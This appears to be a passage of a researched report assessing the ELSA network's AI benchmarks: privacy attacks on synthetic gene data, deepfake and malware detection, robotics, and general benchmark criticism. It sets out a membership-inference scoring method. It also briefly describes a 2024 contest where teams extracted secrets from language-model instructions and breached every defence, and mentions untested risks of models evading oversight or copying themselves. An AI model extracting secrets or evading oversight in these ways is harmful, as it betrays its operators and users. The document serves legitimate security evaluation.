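The 2026 red teams attacked four generators. One appears to be NoisyDiffusion, which *Privacy Preserving Synthetic Gene Expression Data Generation* (2025) presents as an entry to the first challenge. Another uses differential privacy with ε = 10. At that level, the mathematical guarantee alone does not rule out an attack that finds nearly every member with 1% false positives. This generator also draws each gene's value independently, so its synthetic profiles lose much of the relationship between genes that biologists want to study.

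Tucker, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Privacy of Synthetic Gene Expression Data*, report how one red team worked. The attacker sees only the synthetic data and, for the larger dataset, a reference group of 824 other patients. For each candidate patient x, the attacker measures the distance d_syn to the nearest synthetic profile and the distance d_ref to the nearest profile in the reference group. The membership score is

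s(x) = d_ref(x)/P_ref − d_syn(x)/P_syn,

where P_ref and P_syn are typical distances (the 25th percentile over all candidates) that put both terms on the same scale. A high score means that the patient is unusually close to the synthetic data, probably because the generator learned from that patient's profile.

The challenge ranks attacks by AUC, the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, and by the share of members found at a 1% false positive rate. Tucker and colleagues trained an ordinary neural generator, without differential privacy, on random halves of the data and tested their attacks on it. The basic attack found 20% of members in the breast cancer data and 38% in the larger dataset, where its AUC was 0.83.

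The second result also shows how an audit can test developers' privacy claims. If an attack finds 38% of members with a false positive rate of 1%, the generator can't satisfy the formula for any ε below about 3.6, the natural logarithm of 38.

The team then removed the 100 strongest patterns shared across the larger dataset. These mostly reflect cancer type, which any good generator reproduces, while the remaining details are more specific to individual patients. After this step, the attack found 60% of members. The gain is only a rough estimate, because the 60% comes from a single split of the data and the 38% is an average over three generators. The same step didn't help on the breast cancer data, which lacks a separate reference group. Restricting the attack to 63 genes from selected biological pathways made it much weaker, and it found only 11% of members in the larger dataset.

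These are one team's own tests, not the official ranking. They show that realistic synthetic data can expose many of the patients whose records were used to generate it. The tests didn't measure how much differential privacy would have helped, because Tucker and colleagues left the other three generators for later work.

### Human oversight: deepfakes and robots

Human oversight is harder to measure than privacy, which has a formula. ELSA concedes that universal metrics for interpretability may not be possible unless they explicitly involve people, since interpretability means that a person can understand the model. For example, an engineer may understand an explanation that is useless to a patient.

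The agenda proposes several substitutes. Researchers can measure disentanglement, which is how well a model separates features that people recognise. In a model that generates faces, one setting might control hair length and another the smile. Researchers can also score explanations that highlight the parts of an input the model weighted most, although ELSA warns that these highlights may correlate with the decision without explaining it. Qualitative descriptions can cover the number and type of a model's parameters and whether people can interpret the model through pictures or words. Each use case can also have its own metrics, such as safety for robots or, for deepfakes, the clues that show an image was generated. ELSA calls the method of evaluation an open question. For the legal side of oversight, it plans research with policy makers but proposes no metric.

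The multimedia use case set out to test deepfake detection. ELSA suggested measuring precision, recall, F1 and AUC, and comparing detectors with human judges. The first challenge took place in Paris on 2 October 2023. According to DFAD's *Workshop and Challenge on DeepFake Analysis and Detection* (2023), it aimed to evaluate detectors for both "efficacy and explainability". A team from ISTI-CNR, an Italian research institute, came first and a team led by Shanghai Jiao Tong University came second, but DFAD's *Program* (2023) gives no scores for either property. A second challenge followed in June 2024. DFAD's *Program* for that event reserves ten minutes for the top submissions but lists no teams or scores.

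More is known about the data that the use case's two leaders produced. *Contrasting Deepfakes Diffusion via Contrastive Learning and Global-Local Similarities* (Baraldi, Cocchi and colleagues, 2024) presents D³, a collection of 2.3 million real images, each with four artificial images made from the same caption by different generators. A separate test set pairs 4,800 real images with fakes from twelve generators, eight of which are absent from the training data. This matters because a detector that recognises only familiar generators soon becomes outdated. The best version of the team's detector, CoDE, correctly identified 94.7% of the fakes in this harder test on average. A detector that called every image fake would score 100% on this measure, so readers also need the error rate on real images. The score also doesn't measure whether a journalist or moderator could understand why CoDE labelled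 an image fake.

In the robotics use case, ELSA wanted robots that keep a safe distance from people, follow their instructions and explain what they have learned. The benchmark from KTH, the use case's academic lead, instead tests federated learning on a simulated robot arm. *FLAME* (Bou Betran, Longhini and colleagues, 2025) includes four tasks: sliding a block to a target, closing a box, inserting an object onto a square peg and scooping with a spatula. Each task has 420 environments with different lighting, colours, textures and camera positions, and each environment has 100 demonstrations. 400 of the environments act as clients, and the other 20 are for validation and testing.

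FLAME measures the error between the robot's movements and those in the demonstrations, and how often the robot completes the task. The KTH team tried four standard ways of combining the clients' updates. The best completed the box task in 86% of attempts and the block task in 28%, and none completed the other two tasks. Low error didn't guarantee success. With simple averaging, the error was lower for scooping (0.039) than for closing the box (0.062), yet the robot closed the box in 84% of attempts and never completed the scooping task.

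Neither metric measures privacy, safety around people or interpretability. Keeping each robot's data local removes one privacy risk, but FLAME doesn't measure how much the finished model reveals about the homes or workplaces where robots collected the data. The metrics also don't test whether Krum, one of the four methods, resists malicious participants as intended.

### Language models

The agenda has a chapter on large language models but proposes no metric for them. ELSA's main security concern is that these models can't reliably separate instructions from data, or trusted sources from untrusted ones. On privacy, ELSA advises readers to assume, as a first approximation, that a model memorises all its training data. Developers could prevent this with differential privacy, but in 2023 nobody had trained a very large model from scratch with it and reached acceptable accuracy. It was already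 feasible to use differential privacy when adapting an existing model to a small sensitive dataset, as in the invoice competition.

ELSA later linked itself to a contest held at SaTML in 2024. Angelov lists the contest's results paper, co-written by Mario Fritz, beside an "LLM ELSA Benchmark/Challenge". Teams first built defences to stop a language model from revealing a secret in its instructions, then tried to extract other teams' secrets and broke every defence at least once.

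## How the platform has been judged, and how comparable its results are

Most published judgements of the ELSA benchmarks come from ELSA itself. The official one is *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, ELSA's report to the European Commission for September 2022 to February 2024, published on CORDIS. It describes the website, the published data and the first events, which show that ELSA had built the platform, but it gives no figure for how many people used it. It does give figures for other activities, such as more than 120 open-access papers and 81 applications for the first round of start-up funding, from which ELSA chose six.

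The platform is also hard to compare with what ELSA promised. The project objective that CORDIS publishes doesn't mention benchmarks, so it sets no targets for entrants or competitions. The grant agreement may contain such targets.

No report on a later period seems to be public. The closest thing to an outside assessment is the Commission's decision to extend the project, which concerned the whole network. Engel attributes the extension to ELSA's "high-impact results", but writes for CISPA, ELSA's coordinator. Engel's announcement lists over 220 papers, twelve funded start-ups and six entries on the EU's Innovation Radar, a database of innovations from EU-funded research, but gives no figures for the platform.

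### Signs of use

CISPA reported that Mario Fritz, ELSA's coordinator, praised the platform's "successful launch" at the network's 2024 assembly. In April 2026, Angelov called the platform an "internationally successful benchmarking platform".

The platform's competitions drew international entrants. Vu and colleagues include entrants from the Netherlands, China, Czechia, Canada and Italy among the co-authors of the driving results, and the winners of the invoice competition came from the United States and India. Whether the platform was successful depends on the measure. The invoice competition attracted 382 registrations but only 19 submissions, and the malware competition had five qualifying detectors, which are small numbers for a network of more than 40 institutions. According to Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues, who won the malware competition, its participants submitted well-established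 methods from the literature.

Better evidence comes from outsiders who built on the benchmarks. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues used the malware benchmark to test standard methods that nobody had entered in it, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. CAMDA, the data-analysis conference that hosts the health challenge, requires entrants to register and submit their code through ELSA's platform. ELLIS's *ELSA Health Privacy Challenge @ CAMDA* set 4 May 2026 as the deadline for submitting methods, so the platform was still collecting entries in the project's last months. Teams from Emory University in the United States and Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, neither of which was a founding partner, published papers on that challenge in October 2026.

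### After the funding ended

The network announced in ELLIS's *Final ELSA General Assembly* that its last general assembly would take place in Saarbrücken on 5–7 May 2026. EU funding ended on 31 August. In early September, an ELLIS Freiburg page still invited readers to register on the platform, but the page may not have been updated. Angelov described plans for the period ahead, including a summer school, a hackathon and a European initiative on frontier AI, but did not mention the benchmarks. It is therefore unclear whether anyone still maintains them.

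Some of the benchmarks could still be used if the website closed. The cancer data in the health challenge are open access, CAMDA offers starter code, and entrants in the malware competition ran the attack software on their own computers. Researchers with copies could go on comparing methods, but they would lose the common leader board and the organisers' check that everyone had followed the same rules.

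The promised update of the research agenda doesn't seem to have appeared either, so ELSA's published plan for measuring progress still dates from 2023.

### Comparing methods on one task

ELSA's platform is strongest at comparing methods that compete on the same task. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues write that results in malware research were often hard to reproduce, datasets were poor, and the lack of standard datasets made comparisons unfair. To address these problems, ELSA's competition tested every detector under the same conditions, so DeepTrust's lead under attack came from the detector itself.

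Even on one task, the ranking can depend on the metric, as the Boğaziçi team found on the blood-cell data from the 2026 health challenge. *Benchmarking Recent Single-Cell Synthetic Data Generation Methods on the OneK1K Dataset* (Giledereli, Temiz and Sattarzadeh Khanehbargh, 2026) compared three generators of artificial cells. The challenge supplied 633,711 cells from 490 donors for training and about as many from 491 other donors for testing, with 25,834 genes per cell. As a baseline, the team drew each gene's value independently from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts.

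The table below shows some of the results. Two of the metrics use the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two ways of grouping the cells agree. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The last column gives the AUC of a membership-inference attack, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect attack.

| Generator | Correlation of gene activity | Real and synthetic cells grouped separately | Real and synthetic cells grouped together | Attack AUC |
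|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson baseline | 0.998 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| scGFT, remaining genes copied | 0.987 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| scGFT, remaining genes redrawn | 0.984 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| scLDM, remaining genes redrawn | 0.995 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The baseline scores best in the first two columns and worst in the third. It reproduces each gene's average well but not the relationships between genes, so its cells don't mix properly with real ones. The zero for scLDM is an artefact, because that metric compares the first real cell with the first synthetic cell, the second with the second, and so on, but scLDM produces its cells in random order.

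The second row is the most instructive. scGFT alters the 1,118 genes that vary most between cells, and its standard version leaves the other 24,716 at their original values. An attacker can then recognise a training cell by looking for an exact match, and this attack succeeded every time. Yet this version had the highest score for cells grouped together, so a leaderboard that measured only biological usefulness could have put it first. When the team redrew the remaining genes at random, the attack did no better than guessing, but the grouping score fell from 0.46 to 0.34.

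Giledereli and colleagues conclude that the metrics don't correlate with one another, so a generator can look reliable on one and poor on another. They tested only seven configurations, which is too few to establish a general rule. The comparison was also uneven. The team generated only 1% of the cells with the third generator, Cell2Sentence, because a full run would have taken several weeks on a graphics processor. Its developers had also trained the version used on over 57 million cells from public collections, which may have included cells from the challenge.

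A privacy score also depends on the attack used to measure it. Tucker and colleagues, the Emory team, ran several attacks on the same type of generator. On the larger cancer dataset, the DOMIAS-KDE attack had an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing, while the team's basic distance attack reached 0.83. Tested with only DOMIAS-KDE, the generator would have looked private. The AUCs near 0.5 in the table come from a single attack method, so a stronger attack might still succeed.

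The challenge's two official metrics for attacks can also move in opposite directions. When the Emory team gave more weight to genes whose synthetic values differed from those of a reference group, the attack's average performance improved slightly, with the AUC rising from 0.825 to 0.830. But the share of members it found at a 1% false positive rate, where an attacker must be nearly certain, fell from 38.4% to 36.9%.

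### Comparing across use cases

Nobody can use ELSA's scores to decide whether the best malware detector is more trustworthy than the best invoice reader, because the scores measure different things and ELSA never offered a formula to convert one into another.

Comparing losses doesn't show whether privacy or robustness is harder to achieve, because the organisers chose the settings for both tests and no common unit makes them equally strict. After 100 changes, DeepTrust still caught about a quarter of the malware that it caught without an attack. At ε = 1, the best invoice model kept about two thirds of the best score without differential privacy. Robustness would have looked much easier to achieve with a limit of 25 changes.

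Scores aren't comparable even between use cases that share a grand challenge. The driving benchmark measures robustness to weather, dirt and unknown objects, whereas two of the three malware tracks measure robustness to an attacker. Privacy in the invoice competition meant mathematically proven protection for whole companies, while in the health challenge it means resistance to attacks that target single records.

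The use cases share only a procedure, but this still helps a researcher who knows one benchmark quickly understand another. ELSA described its grand challenges as "measured by Benchmarks", which can only mean that each challenge has several separate measurements. There is no overall score for Europe's progress on robustness or privacy.

### Conflicts between the properties

ELSA warned that desirable properties can conflict. It called the theoretical relations among robustness, privacy, fairness and explainability unclear, and planned research on how much of one a developer must give up to gain another. A benchmark can reveal such a conflict only if it scores the same model on both properties.

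ELSA's malware, invoice and health competitions each measure usefulness alongside one other property at a time. None measures robustness and privacy together, and none scores fairness.

In federated learning, many systems protect privacy with secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. Many robust methods stop malicious clients from sabotaging the model by comparing individual updates and discarding suspicious ones. ELSA noted that many of these methods are incompatible with secure aggregation, because the server can't see the individual updates. The invoice competition could have tested this conflict by including a malicious client among its ten, but its tracks measured only communication and privacy.

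ELSA gave another example from robotics, where the noise that protects people's data can make a robot's movements less accurate and therefore less safe. Developers therefore can't simply add a privacy tool to a safety tool. The robotics benchmark doesn't measure privacy or safety.

A single privacy score can hide unfair differences between groups of patients. Of the 1,089 breast cancer patients in the health challenge, 562 had the most common subtype and 40 had the rarest. Tucker and colleagues note that a generator is more likely to memorise patients from small groups, so an average over all patients could look acceptable while those 40 are much more exposed. For a similar reason, Giledereli and colleagues recommend examining privacy donor by donor.

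### Comparing over time

To measure progress, organisers have to repeat a test under the same conditions. ELSA planned this for malware, with regular evaluation rounds on newly collected apps. The 2025 competition had rounds, but its newest apps dated from mid-2022. Its results show how detectors' performance changed over a past period, but not whether the detectors of 2025 were better than those of 2022.

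The driving challenge ran again in 2025 with its original tracks, so its results can be compared with those from 2024 if the test images and scoring stayed the same. The health challenge also ran twice, but its results are harder to compare. If red teams find more members in one year than in the year before, the attacks may have improved or the generators may have become worse. The organisers could separate the two causes by running new attacks on old generators and old attacks on new ones, which should be feasible because entrants submit their code.

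Reusing the same test data can make progress look greater than it is. Developers increasingly start with models trained on large amounts of public data, and ELSA warned that they may be unable to tell whether the test data were included. Scores could then rise because the models had already been trained on the test data. New test data avoid this problem but make results harder to compare from year to year, so organisers need a mix of old and new.

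### General criticism of safety benchmarks

Researchers have made similar complaints about AI benchmarks in general. Maria Eriksson and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, reviewed about a hundred critical studies in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, published in 2025. They grouped the problems under nine headings, from poor data documentation to commercial influence.

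Some of these criticisms hardly apply to ELSA. The review criticizes benchmarks for concentrating on text, but ELSA's cover street scenes, apps, genes and robot arms. Benchmarks also lose their value when the best models approach a perfect score. ELSA's are far from that point, since the best detector in the first malware track missed four fifths of malicious apps after 100 changes to each app.

ELSA is partly open to the criticism of weak validity, meaning that a test doesn't measure what its name promises. Narrow tasks help, because "catches malware after 25 changed features" is a much clearer claim than "safe". Validity is still weak when someone treats the score as evidence of security in general. ELSA's best defence is to publish the threat model alongside the score, so readers can see what the test left out.

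A more serious objection is that entrants can game the tests. Those in the malware competition had the attack code and could tune their defences to it. There are good reasons to publish the code, since security shouldn't depend on hiding the test and outsiders can find faults in open code, but a fixed attack is still not a sufficient test. The health challenge handles this better because its red teams can invent new attacks.

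The review also raises the problem of dangers that nobody has thought to test. ELSA acknowledged this problem in its agenda, where it recommended monitoring and backup systems for failures that designers can't foresee. A larger set of tests reduces the problem, but no benchmark can eliminate it.

Another criticism is that widely used benchmarks miss some of the risks covered by the EU's AI Act. In *Bench-2-CoP*, also from 2025, Matteo Prandi and colleagues compared nearly 195,000 questions from these benchmarks with the risks that the Act associates with general-purpose models. They found no questions on some of the most serious risks, such as a model evading human oversight or copying itself. ELSA's six use cases don't cover these risks either, and weren't designed to. They are more relevant to the robustness that the Act requires of high-risk systems, but are of almost no use for assessing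 the equality and transparency it also requires.

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry-backed consortium MLCommons, takes nearly the opposite approach to ELSA. It tests general-purpose chat models on twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and hate. For version 1.0, MLCommons wrote 24,000 prompts and kept half of them secret. Other AI models check whether each answer breaks the rules, and the tested system receives one of five grades from "poor" to "excellent". The top grade requires fewer than one unacceptable answer in a thousand.

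A company choosing a chatbot can use an AILuminate grade without reading a paper, and the secret prompts make it harder for developers to train for the test. But AILuminate depends on a long rulebook about what counts as unacceptable and on AI judges that make mistakes. Version 1.0 also used single prompts without the tricks of a determined attacker. ELSA's malware benchmark assumes such an attacker and has a label for every app, so scoring requires no judgement about an answer's tone or intent. But its result applies to one task, and a buyer needs some expertise to understand it.
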